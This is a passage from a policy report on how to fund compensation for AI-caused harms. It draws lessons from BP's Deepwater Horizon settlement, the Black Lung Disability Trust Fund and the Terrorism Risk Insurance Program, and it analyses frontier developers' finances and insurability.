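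On another reading, the Gulf coast was lucky that the company responsible was BP. BP was worth roughly $190 billion before the spill, and its operations had generated $27.7 billion in cash in 2009. It had bought very little outside insurance, but it could carry the risk itself because money kept coming in. Its share price fell by about half in two months, but its oil from Alaska and Azerbaijan sold for the same price as before. The government halted new deepwater drilling for several months but let existing wells keep producing. BP sold more than $30 billion of oil fields and other assets, which buyers wanted and which had nothing to do with the leak.

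The second reading is stronger for anyone designing a fund. The government had real leverage over BP, partly by design, so the deal was not just luck. The same Act applied to Taylor's leak, but leverage only works on a company that has money and wants to stay in business.

### Could an AI developer do the same?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the easiest company to check because it had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its figures need careful interpretation, starting with how much it has promised to spend on computing.

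The first widely quoted figure, $518 billion over a decade, comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic described about 80% of it as non-cancellable or payable whether or not it uses the computers. The rest was mostly an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, which was largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) says the public version, released on 26 October, confirmed a series of Reuters reports. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that the company left out the overall total. An amended filing then gave $895.4 billion, and by 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred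 by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cautions against comparing this total directly with the Reuters figure, since many of the payments stretch to 2045.

Market value is even easier to misread. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price and about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50 a share, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion. The shares closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That drop cut Anthropic's market value by roughly $260 billion, more than all the money it had available to spend.

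| Anthropic, late 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Market value at the opening price | about 2,000 |
| Market value at the offer price | about 1,500 |
| Cash, short-term investments and credit lines, 30 September | 146.6 |
| Expected proceeds of the share sale | 79.4 |
| Revenue, January to September | 33.2 |
| Computing and infrastructure commitments | 900.9 |
| Part of those commitments due by September 2027 | 70.7 |

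The third row comes from UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Adding the share sale gives about $226 billion. With that, Anthropic could fill a $20 billion escrow at once, whereas BP paid in instalments. It could probably survive a $65 billion bill too, but would have to renegotiate some of its computing contracts or raise more money. At least one frontier developer could therefore pay for an AI disaster the size of Deepwater Horizon, which is better than critics of the industry sometimes assume.

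Anthropic's money is mostly investors' capital that it plans to spend on computing power, and it would struggle to replace that money from income. Before the spill, BP's market value was about seven times its yearly operating cash flow. Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, its value at the offer price was nearly 200 times its yearly cash flow. Nearly all of that value depends on future growth, so little of it would survive a catastrophe caused by Claude.

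Revenue could fall just as quickly. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) stresses that the company's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills stay fixed. In a bankruptcy, suppliers with claims under its computing contracts would compete with victims for whatever was left. Anthropic also could not easily raise money by selling assets, as BP did, because it leases much of its hardware and its most valuable asset might be the model that had caused the harm.

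Some of Anthropic's backers would be in trouble as well. Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier, distributor and competitor. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has guaranteed part of the financing for a $63 billion equipment deal and could lose up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay. UA.News relays reporting in which the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If a fund were set up to bill these companies after a disaster, they might all be short of money at once.

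Less is public about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Neither number measures how much cash it could pay victims. Its computing plans include a share of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project with several partners.

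Google looks the most like BP. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion and a profit of about $130 billion in 2025, largely from advertising, which people would presumably keep buying after an AI accident. But even Google is looking for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

### Insurance adds very little

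OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is less than 0.5% of BP's bill. OpenAI was considering insuring itself by setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

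Self-insurance can be sensible for lawsuits of that size, but it does nothing about the judgment-proof problem, because it only sets aside money that creditors could already reach. A reserve would help victims more if outside trustees held it and the company could not spend it on chips.

Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) cites the lack of reliable data on past incidents and the fear of enormous losses as reasons for insurers to avoid covering AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic telling investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

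### Would it want to pay?

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could agree to an escrow even if other shareholders objected. The company's stated public-benefit purpose might give them a reason to. But BP's executives had strong reasons to settle that an AI developer would lack. BP already owed unlimited cleanup costs and faced a penalty for every barrel spilled. The fines in California's and New York's frontier AI laws are far smaller, and neither law names a party that must pay the victims. A government liability shield would further weaken the pressure to settle.

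BP also could not dispute where the oil was coming from, since cameras on the seabed were broadcasting the leak live. After a large cyberattack, a developer might sincerely doubt that its model had played much of a part, and its lawyers would advise it not to volunteer $20 billion before finding out. Many smaller developers could not raise that sum. Some may have closed by the time their models do damage, and if they had released those models for anyone to download, nobody could recall them. The harm could then continue, as Taylor Energy's leak did, but probably without a trust like Taylor's to pay for dealing with it.

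Some critics want Congress to require the money in advance. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2026) proposes a federal licence for frontier developers, with insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" and a power to pause development that no computing contract could override. Legislators would have to decide which harms are plausible, but an initial deposit is affordable. A deposit of $20 billion would have taken about a quarter of what Anthropic expected to raise from its share sale. It would cover the early years of costs from a disaster like Deepwater Horizon, but only 2% of a trillion-dollar loss.

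## The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund: slow harm with no provable culprit

Everyone knew whose well was leaking in the Gulf of Mexico, but a retired coal miner with scarred lungs usually can't show which company's dust caused the scarring. By the time he is ill, the company may have closed. In 1969 the United States created a compensation scheme for these miners that works largely by requiring less proof, so it is a useful precedent for AI harms that build up slowly and that nobody can trace. The scheme has helped hundreds of thousands of people, but its trust fund has been short of money since it opened in 1978.

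### A disease that arrives late

Black lung disease, which doctors call coal workers' pneumoconiosis, comes from breathing coal dust for years. The dust scars the lungs, so they take in less oxygen. Early cases often cause little trouble, but the advanced form can kill a miner or leave him needing a lung transplant. There is no cure, according to *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023).

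The scarring can get worse even after a miner is no longer exposed to coal dust. Ramlagan (2024), in *New rule cracks down on coal companies’ abandonment of black lung liabilities*, reports that early symptoms typically don't qualify miners for benefits. The disabling stage often comes after the miner has retired or changed careers, or after the mine has closed.

Suppose a smoker has worked for ten years at each of four mines, each owned by a different company. Perhaps it took all forty years of dust to disable him, or perhaps the ten years at the dustiest mine would have been enough. An X-ray can't show which mine's dust scarred his lungs. To work out each company's share, he would need dust readings from all four mines going back decades, and he is unlikely to find them. Each company can blame the other three or his smoking.

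For some miners the delay has become shorter. As easily mined coal runs out, they cut through more sandstone, which gives off silica dust about 20 times as toxic as coal dust, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat*. Doctors now regularly find black lung in patients in their 30s and 40s, according to WPSU's *Pa. Rep. Lee introduces bill to boost black lung disease payments* (2026). Among central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground, fewer than one in ten had the disease in 1999, but one in five had it in 2018. The latest figure, published in August 2026, is 32.5%, according to WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026).

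### How Congress replaced proof

Congress created the federal programme because state compensation systems were failing miners with black lung. At first the government paid claims out of general taxes, and nearly 510,000 people had qualified by the end of 1974, according to the Supreme Court's *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co* (1976). For later claims Congress wanted the coal companies to pay, under these rules:

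- *Last employer.* The last coal company to employ the miner generally owes all of his benefits. A company that has taken over its assets inherits the duty.
- *Ten years.* If a miner has black lung and worked in mines for at least ten years, the law presumes that mining caused it.
- *Fifteen years.* If a miner worked for at least fifteen years underground, or in similar conditions, and a lung problem has totally disabled him, the law presumes that black lung is responsible, even if his X-ray looks clear. Congress withdrew this rule for claims filed from 1982 and restored it in 2010.
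- *Advanced disease.* If tests show the advanced form, the law treats the miner as totally disabled, and the company cannot argue otherwise.

A company can still contest the ten-year and fifteen-year presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

The last-employer rule will often assign responsibility for an individual miner's illness to the wrong company. A company that employed him for his final three years may owe benefits for damage that mostly happened elsewhere. But some of its former miners will have moved to other companies, so the errors partly cancel out, though less so for a company that outlives its rivals.

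The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays benefits when no company can. It also pays when a company hasn't started paying within 30 days of a decision, and it can then try to get the money back. Szymendera and colleagues calculate that these recoveries have averaged only about 1% of the fund's receipts since 1995. The basic benefit in 2026 is $793.60 a month, plus medical care.

### Charging companies for the past

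In *Usery*, 22 coal operators challenged the scheme. They accepted having to compensate current and future miners, but objected to paying for people who had left mining before the law existed. The companies had broken no law at the time, and they said part of the danger had been unknown.

The Supreme Court ruled against the coal companies in 1976. It said it would hesitate to approve a charge for past conduct as a deterrent or punishment. But it accepted this charge as a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work, meaning the companies and their customers. In the Court's view, Congress was making each company bear an "actual, measurable cost of his business".

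The operators also complained that newer companies, with no retired miners to pay for, could undercut them. The Court left that issue to Congress. Established AI developers would probably make the same complaint about a law that charged them for harm done by models they had since retired.

The Court also upheld the presumptions, which needed only a "rational connection" between what the miner proves and what the law infers from it. Congress had heard medical evidence that black lung was noticeably common after ten years in the mines and became steadily more common from fifteen years onward. The operators objected that some mines were dustier than others, but the Court thought a miner could hardly be expected to prove past dust levels.

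*Usery* leaves limits on whom Congress can charge and for what. The Court noted that damage from causes unrelated to a company's conduct can hardly count as a cost of its business. In 1998, it struck down, by five votes to four, a different law, which made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left coal mining.

### A tax that never caught up

The fund gets most of its money from a tax on each ton of coal. The tax is twice as high for underground coal as for surface coal, and both rates are capped at a set share of the coal's sale price.

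| In force from | Underground, per ton | Surface, per ton | Maximum share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1978 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| January 1982 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 4% |
| 1986 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2019 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| January 2020 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2022 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| October 2022 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |

The two recent cuts happened because Congress had made the higher rates temporary and let them lapse, as it did with Superfund's levies. Congress made the higher rates permanent in 2022 but has never linked them to inflation, and prices have roughly tripled since 1986. Benefits are tied to federal pay, so they have kept rising. The basic benefit was $196.80 a month at the time of *Usery* and has since quadrupled, while the tax on underground coal has only a little more than doubled since it began.

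During the debates of 1977, Congress considered a better design that would have let the Labor Department adjust the tax whenever the fund needed more money. Another proposal would have charged more for coal with a higher heat content, which people believed was more likely to cause the disease, but some worried that it would be hard to administer. Congress chose fixed rates and has had to vote on every change.

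When the coal tax falls short, the fund borrows from the Treasury with interest. By the end of fiscal 2008 it owed $10.4 billion. Congress then forgave part of the debt and let the fund refinance the rest, which brought the total down to $6.2 billion a year later. Officials expected the fund to be free of debt by 2040, but tax receipts have been lower than they hoped.

Szymendera and colleagues put the fund's debt at $4.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2021. That year the fund borrowed $2.2 billion, and the tax brought in $286 million. They expected the tax to raise close to $1.2 billion over the five years to 2025, and benefits and administration to cost about $1.1 billion. Since five years of those costs come to only half of what the fund borrowed in 2021, most of the borrowing must have gone towards old loans. The tax can roughly cover current benefits, but it leaves about $20 million a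 year for the debt. At that rate the fund would need more than 200 years to repay $4.6 billion, even if the Treasury charged no interest.

The most widely quoted projection is gloomier. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the debt could reach $15 billion by 2050. *US black lung fund will need taxpayer bailout if coal tax falls* (Free Malaysia Today, 2018) reports that this figure assumed the tax cut scheduled for 2019. Congress has since reversed that cut, so the figure is a poor guide to where the debt is heading now. However, GAO also thought that keeping the higher rates would probably not be enough to clear the debt.

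GAO also tested other remedies. Raising the tax by 25%, which is less than 28 cents a ton for underground coal, would have paid off the debt by 2050, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2018), a law firm that represents miners. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Black Lung Resurgence* explains that Congress could instead have let the tax fall and forgiven $7.8 billion of debt in 2019.

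### Old claims, new coal

The fund falls short because it collects the levy when claims arrive, after coal production has fallen. Suppose an industry digs a billion tons of coal a year, and the dust causes illness that will cost $500 million a year three decades later. A levy of 50 cents a ton would cover the cost if the fund collected it at the time and saved it. If the fund waits for the claims, it needs $1 a ton if production has halved by then, or $2 if production has fallen by three quarters. Each increase also makes coal more expensive compared with gas, so customers may buy less of it.

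The black lung fund, like Japan's nuclear compensation fund, had no chance to build reserves before paying claims. Miners were already sick when it opened, and it took on claims from miners who had left the industry before 1970. It also had to repay the Treasury for benefits going back to 1974. American coal production has since fallen to about half its 2008 peak. The think tank Brookings (2021) counted about 25,000 retired miners receiving benefits in 2021, when the industry employed about 41,000 people.

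The tax doesn't apply to exports, which made up about 13% of production, or to lignite, a cheap brown coal that made up about 8%. Mining coal for export exposes miners to the same dust, but in 1998 a federal court ruled that taxing exports was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Excise Tax on Coal* (2004) reports that the government had by then collected about $1.3 billion on exports, and estimates that it would have to return about $270 million. The tax is also capped at a share of the coal's price, and in fiscal 2021 about half of surface coal was cheap enough to be taxed at less than the full rate.

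AI developers' revenue is growing quickly, so a levy on current sales can easily pay for the smaller harms of earlier years. This growth hides a levy that is too low, because the fund looks healthy until sales level off or customers switch to free models. Claims for past harms then keep coming after the levy's income has stopped growing or fallen. A fund for slow AI harms would need to set money aside as people use the systems, before anyone knows how many of them will fall ill.

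### Companies that left their bills behind

The trust fund was supposed to be a last resort. Coal companies must either buy insurance for black lung claims or get permission to insure themselves, an option OpenAI was considering for AI claims. A self-insured company has to post security that the government can use if the company fails. Some companies had posted as little as 3% of what they might owe, according to WKYU's *New federal rule seeks to protect black lung victim funds* (2024).

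Three self-insured companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. In June 2019, GAO said that insolvent self-insured companies had passed more than $310 million in expected benefits to the fund since 2014. The next year, it raised the estimate for the three bankruptcies to $865 million, about three years of coal tax revenue at the fiscal 2021 rate.

In December 2024 the Department of Labor ordered self-insured companies to secure 100% of their black lung liabilities, down from the 120% it had first proposed. A lawyer for two large mining companies had called the rule arbitrary. The rule may never have had much effect. *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026) cites a letter from two Democratic members of Congress, who said the department had privately told companies it would not enforce the rule. In July 2026 the department proposed a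 replacement that would let the financially strongest companies secure as little as 10% of their liabilities.

It can be reasonable to require less security from financially strong companies, because they are less likely to default and could invest the money that security ties up. Hearthway, in *Protecting black lung fund vital*, defended an earlier system that also matched security to the risk of default. But a credit rating describes a company now, while its youngest miners may fall ill in 2055. If the company weakens in the meantime, the government has to demand more security just when the company is least able to provide it. TEPCO faced a similar demand after Fukushima.

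The same rule would rate frontier developers very favorably. Anthropic's bank balance in late 2026 would probably earn it an excellent score, but that balance is little help in predicting who will still exist to pay claims in twenty years.

### Who bears the mistakes

The best argument for the presumptions is that requiring ordinary proof would deny benefits to many people who really are ill, because X-rays miss cases. In one study that Congress considered, doctors examined about 200 dead miners whose X-rays had shown no black lung and found that about a quarter had it. Congress had to decide who should lose when unreliable evidence is wrong, and it decided that the miner should not. Hearthway points out that the fund's deficits have also never put benefits at risk, because the Treasury must lend whatever the fund needs to pay them.

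But the presumptions also make coal companies pay for some illness that coal did not cause. The scheme covers any chronic lung disease that arises from mining, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes. Government scientists attributed 79% of American deaths from that disease between 1997 and 2001 to cigarettes. The proportion must be lower among people who spent decades underground. Even so, some miners who smoked probably receive benefits for damage that tobacco alone caused, though a company would struggle to prove this in any individual case.

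The scheme also errs by paying nothing to some people harmed by coal dust. It doesn't cover railway workers, power station staff or neighbours of the mines, even if they breathed the dust. A miner's wife can't claim for lung disease from washing his work clothes. These exclusions keep the scheme manageable.

Even miners the scheme covers can wait years for benefits. Companies can argue about whether a miner has the disease, how bad it is and who employed him last. Companies or other parties disputed 40% of the claims the Labor Department approved between 2013 and 2024, and an appealed claim typically took three years or more, according to Mother Jones' *Sickened coal miners plead for their black lung benefits as cases surge* (2026). In that period, 390 people won benefits, lost them on appeal and became liable to pay the money back. Josh Armes, who mined coal for 38 years and now needs an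 oxygen tank, has been fighting a company's appeal since 2014.

The fund's debt is now used to argue against raising miners' benefits. The basic benefit is only about 60% of what it would be if it had kept up with inflation since 1969, and a bill in Congress would raise it to $1,252.50 a month. Representative Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, accused the bill's supporters of undermining the trust fund and "sticking taxpayers with the bill". King (2026), in *There's no excuse for not raising black lung benefits*, replies that coal companies should pay because miners fell ill working for them. King is right that they ought to pay, but many of the companies that ran those mines are gone, so a higher tax would fall on the remaining companies and their customers. Congress avoided that conflict for decades by undercharging the industry while it was large, and taxpayers have covered much of the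 difference.

Like Superfund's levy, the tax does little for safety, because an underground mine pays the same rate however dusty it is. The last-employer rule gives a company more reason to control dust, but the incentive is weak if claims may come thirty years later and the company can avoid paying them through bankruptcy.

### What a presumption needs

A presumption can be right for some people in a group and wrong for others. If people exposed to a hazard get an illness R times as often as similar people who were not exposed, the hazard caused (R − 1)/R of their cases. When R is 10, nine payments in ten go to people whose illness the hazard caused. When R is 2, half do, and when R is 1.2, only one in six. R is enormous for the dust disease itself, because people who never breathe coal dust don't get it, but much lower for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

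To make that bet sensibly, a legislature needs three things:

- *A recognisable injury.* Doctors can see the scars of black lung on an X-ray, most of the time, and measure how well someone breathes.
- *A known exposed group.* Miners are on a payroll, and researchers can compare their lungs with other people's.
- *A record of exposure.* Years of employment stand in for dust. Coal miners also get a free chest X-ray soon after they start work, which gives doctors something to compare later ones with.

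Someone has to keep these records before anyone is sick, when they look like a needless expense. In November 2026 federal regulators proposed dropping quarterly tests for silica dust and letting mines test as often as they consider necessary, according to WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026). The proposal would also end required initial medical exams for new miners outside the coal industry. WKYU notes that sick miners often rely on these exams to show that their work made them sick. The regulators expect mines to save $28.7 million a year.

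### Loss of trust in information

If AI-generated text and video gradually made people unsure what to believe, this could badly damage a democracy, but a compensation fund would struggle to find the victims because a loss of trust can't be diagnosed the way black lung can. Surveys might show that trust is falling, but people have plenty of reasons to distrust politicians and newspapers that are unrelated to AI. Some of the decline might even be healthy, since people surrounded by convincing fakes should be more sceptical.

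The exposed group would be almost everyone who goes online, including people who have never used an AI system. Researchers could hardly estimate R without an unexposed group for comparison. They would also lack records of how much synthetic material each person has seen. Labels would help if every developer attached them, but propagandists would remove them.

So this harm fails all three conditions. Some losses within it are easier to identify. A woman who sent her savings to a caller using her son's cloned voice knows what she lost and may still have a record of the call. For the wider damage, a government could tax developers and spend the money on journalism or better ways to verify images, but that would be a public service, which people could benefit from without proving an injury.

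### Psychiatric injury linked to chatbots

Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, claiming that chatbots contributed to suicides. Other users have reportedly developed delusions during long conversations. A presumption of causation is more plausible for these harms because each case involves an identifiable patient.

A chatbot user could have a far better record of exposure than a coal miner has. The company can log every message with the time it was sent, so a court could see how long someone talked to the chatbot and whether it encouraged a delusion. The account also identifies the company, so for most users courts wouldn't need a last-employer rule or a rule such as market-share liability, which splits the bill among companies according to their sales. But the company controls the logs and may delete them, and a model running on someone's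 own computer may leave none. A law could require companies to keep the logs for years, although storing millions of people's private conversations would create another risk.

A psychiatrist can diagnose psychosis, but it looks much the same whether or not a chatbot was involved. In that respect it is more like a smoker's lung disease, which can have other causes, than black lung, which is caused by coal dust.

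The hardest part is showing that heavy users fall ill more often because of chatbots. Suppose 3,000 of 10 million heavy users would have a first psychotic episode in a given year without chatbots. If chatbots raise the rate by 20%, there will be 3,600 cases. A presumption covering all heavy users would pay all 3,600 people, although chatbots caused only 600 of the cases. If chatbots made such episodes five times as common, 12,000 of the 15,000 payments would go to people whose episodes were caused by chatbots.

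Mental illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. A man who is becoming manic, for example, may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Black lung doesn't pose this problem, because people don't become coal miners as a result of lung scarring. Researchers would need to know how much people used chatbots before their first symptoms. They could also check whether episodes became more or less common after a company changed its model.

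If such studies found a large enough effect, a legislature could write a fairly narrow presumption. It might cover people with no history of psychosis who fell ill after months of heavy use, and whose logs show the chatbot endorsing the delusion. The company could then try to show another cause. A presumption this narrow would miss some real victims but avoid payments for thousands of illnesses that would have happened anyway.

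A fund for these injuries might also avoid coal's worst financial problem. If people fall ill within months of using a chatbot, the company that harmed them will probably still be in business, and the levy will fall on roughly the industry that caused the damage. But if children who grow up with AI companions develop problems only in adulthood, a levy introduced then would fall on whichever companies had survived.

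## Terrorism insurance: setting a price without a record of losses

When Congress set the coal tax, it could count sick miners. No trillion-dollar AI disaster has happened yet, so a levy to pay for one would have to be based on something other than past claims. American insurers had a similar problem pricing terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress avoided the problem by creating a programme in which the government shares the losses from terrorism and charges for its help only after an attack.

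### Why insurers withdrew

Before the September 11 attacks, commercial insurance policies generally didn't exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then started excluding terrorism, and businesses could hardly buy terrorism cover at any price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

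An insurer that covers a million buildings against fire sees thousands of fires a year and can use that record to set its prices. Insurers pricing terrorism coverage in late 2001 had only one enormous attack to work from. They couldn't tell whether the next would come within months or not for a century, and a single attack could produce claims on hundreds of an insurer's policies at once.

Lenders often want to see insurance before they finance a building, so Congress feared that the withdrawal would delay construction and raise rents. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 and set the programme to expire at the end of 2005, to give the industry time to gather data and build the capacity to cover terrorism privately (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress has since renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027, and in June 2026 a bill for another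 long extension was pending. Private insurers carry more of the risk than they did at first, but they still rely on the guarantee.

### How the programme shares a loss

Companies that sell the main kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance must offer terrorism cover, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The Act doesn't set the price, and customers can decline. The government helps with losses under these rules:

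- *Certification.* The Treasury Secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism. It must cause at least $5 million of losses, and the attackers must have meant to coerce the public or the government.
- *Trigger.* The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a year.
- *Deductible.* Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered kinds of insurance.
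- *Federal share.* The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible.
- *Cap.* The government and the insurers together pay no more than $100 billion a year. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing for losses above the cap.

For example, an insurer with $5 billion of premiums has a deductible of $1 billion. If an attack costs it $3 billion, the government pays 80% of the other $2 billion, or $1.6 billion, and the insurer pays $1.4 billion in all.

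The programme probably wouldn't cover a cyberattack that an AI system carried out on its own, because the Act requires that "an individual or individuals" committed an attack before it can be certified.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, it gets its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Every business with a policy in the covered lines pays the surcharge, even if it declined terrorism cover. If the industry's own payments stay below a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), recoupment is compulsory and the Treasury must collect 140% of the amount it has to recover.

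For moderate attacks, this returns more than the federal government paid. For the largest attacks, the required recovery may return only part of the federal money. Suppose an attack costs $100 billion and hits insurers whose deductibles add up to $20 billion. The insurers pay $36 billion and the government pays $64 billion. The industry has paid $22.7 billion less than the threshold, so the Treasury must collect 140% of that gap, or about $32 billion. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to recover any of the rest.

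Recoupment lets the government set charges after an attack, when the losses are known, so it doesn't have to estimate how often terrorists will strike. The American nuclear industry's retrospective premium works in a similar way, but the terrorism programme can collect from a much larger group. Insurers collected $327 billion of premiums in the covered lines in 2025 from businesses across the economy, most of which would survive an attack. A fund for AI could bill only a handful of frontier developers, unless the government put the surcharge on all businesses. Businesses such as dentists and hardware shops would then pay for the disaster, and the surcharge would give developers no additional reason to be careful.

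Insurers still have to price the share of losses they keep. The Treasury estimates that they earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, not counting insurers that businesses set up to cover themselves. That is between 1% and 2% of their total premiums in the covered lines. State law requires workers' compensation insurance to cover terrorism. Among insurers that charged separately for this in 2025, the charge made up 0.3% of the premium in Vermont and 19% in Washington, D.C. The rates come partly from computer models of possible attacks.

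### What a clean record can tell an insurer

In the programme's first two decades, the Treasury did not certify a single attack. This is weak evidence that insurers charged too much, because twenty years is a short time in which to observe rare events.

Suppose disasters arrive independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n years without a disaster would be less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and any lower rate, including zero, fits the record reasonably well. The last column of this table shows the bound multiplied by a loss of $1 trillion.

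| Years without a disaster | Upper bound on disasters per year | Highest yearly charge that fits the record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | $750 billion |
| 20 | 0.15 | $150 billion |
| 300 | 0.01 | $10 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | $1 billion |

Frontier AI has a record of about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The right annual charge for a trillion-dollar disaster, based on that record alone, could be anything from nothing to $750 billion. The top of that range would mean three such disasters every four years. Almost nobody believes the rate is that high, but they reject it because of what they think about AI and the world's defences, since the record is too short to rule it out. An insurer would need 3,000 years without such a disaster to show from experience alone that the annual rate is below one in a thousand.

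Even this calculation overstates how much we can learn from the AI record, because it assumes that the rate stays the same. The models of 2026 can do much that the models of 2022 couldn't, so a 2023 without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk from newer models. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) recount that in April 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from one new model, Claude Mythos.

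Smaller accidents are more common, and projects such as the AI Incident Database collect public reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the news. An insurer could use these reports to learn which kinds of claims to expect, but they rarely include a dollar figure, and nobody knows how much AI use went smoothly for each failure that made the news. If losses are fat-tailed, small incidents are also a poor guide to the largest ones.

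### The Treasury's yearly data call

Since the record says so little, the Treasury has insurers work through attacks that haven't happened. It collected its first programme data in 2016, when taking part was voluntary, and it has included an imaginary attack in every mandatory data call since 2017. The exercise goes like this:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a scenario, giving the time, place and physical effects of the attack. Each year's scenario is new, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).
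2. The Treasury publishes the scenario along with its other reporting forms. Insurers with less than $10 million of premiums in the covered lines don't have to report, and other small insurers can skip the scenario.
3. Each remaining insurer checks which of its policies the attack would affect and estimates the total loss.
4. The insurer works out how much of that loss would fall on its customers, on its reinsurers, on the government and on itself.
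5. An outside contractor combines the answers and removes the insurers' names. The Treasury publishes the results in a report to Congress every two years.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets out the 2026 scenario. At 11 a.m. on 10 June 2025, terrorists hijack a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast, equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, destroys everything within 100 metres and damages buildings up to 500 metres away, including eleven data centres and a substation. It kills 40% of the insured workers in the area.

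At the same time, the group uses malware to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States. Each insurer has to pick the provider whose failure would cost it the most. A quarter of the service comes back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and the rest after a week.

The insurers' answers add up to $14.6 billion.

| Who pays in the 2026 scenario | $ billion | Share |
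|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | 5.0 | 34% |
| Private reinsurers, within those deductibles | 3.5 | 24% |
| Government | 4.8 | 33% |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | 0.6 | 4% |
| Private reinsurers, above those deductibles | 0.6 | 4% |

The cyberattack accounts for about $12.9 billion and the exploding plane for about $1.6 billion. The Treasury expects it would recover all of its payments. At the 140% rate, it would collect about $6.8 billion, or roughly 2% of one year's premiums in the covered lines.

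Insurers can produce these figures because they know where their customers' buildings are and how much each policy would pay. The Treasury also simplifies the task by specifying how long the cloud outage lasts and telling them to assume that exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure don't apply. It has them leave out fines and legal liability. It has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. Liability made up an estimated 12% of the losses from the September 2001 attacks, but it would be most of what an AI developer would have to pay.

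Losses can also be far larger than in the Ashburn scenario. Carpenter and colleagues report losses of more than $240 billion for one modelled attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation. That is over twice the programme's cap. If all of those losses were insured under the programme, at least $140 billion would go unpaid unless Congress passed a new law.

### A data call for AI

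Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants the government to run a similar exercise for AI. He set out the theory in an earlier paper with different co-authors, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on history sees only the first group. Writing scenarios helps people imagine events from the last group, so that someone can start estimating them.

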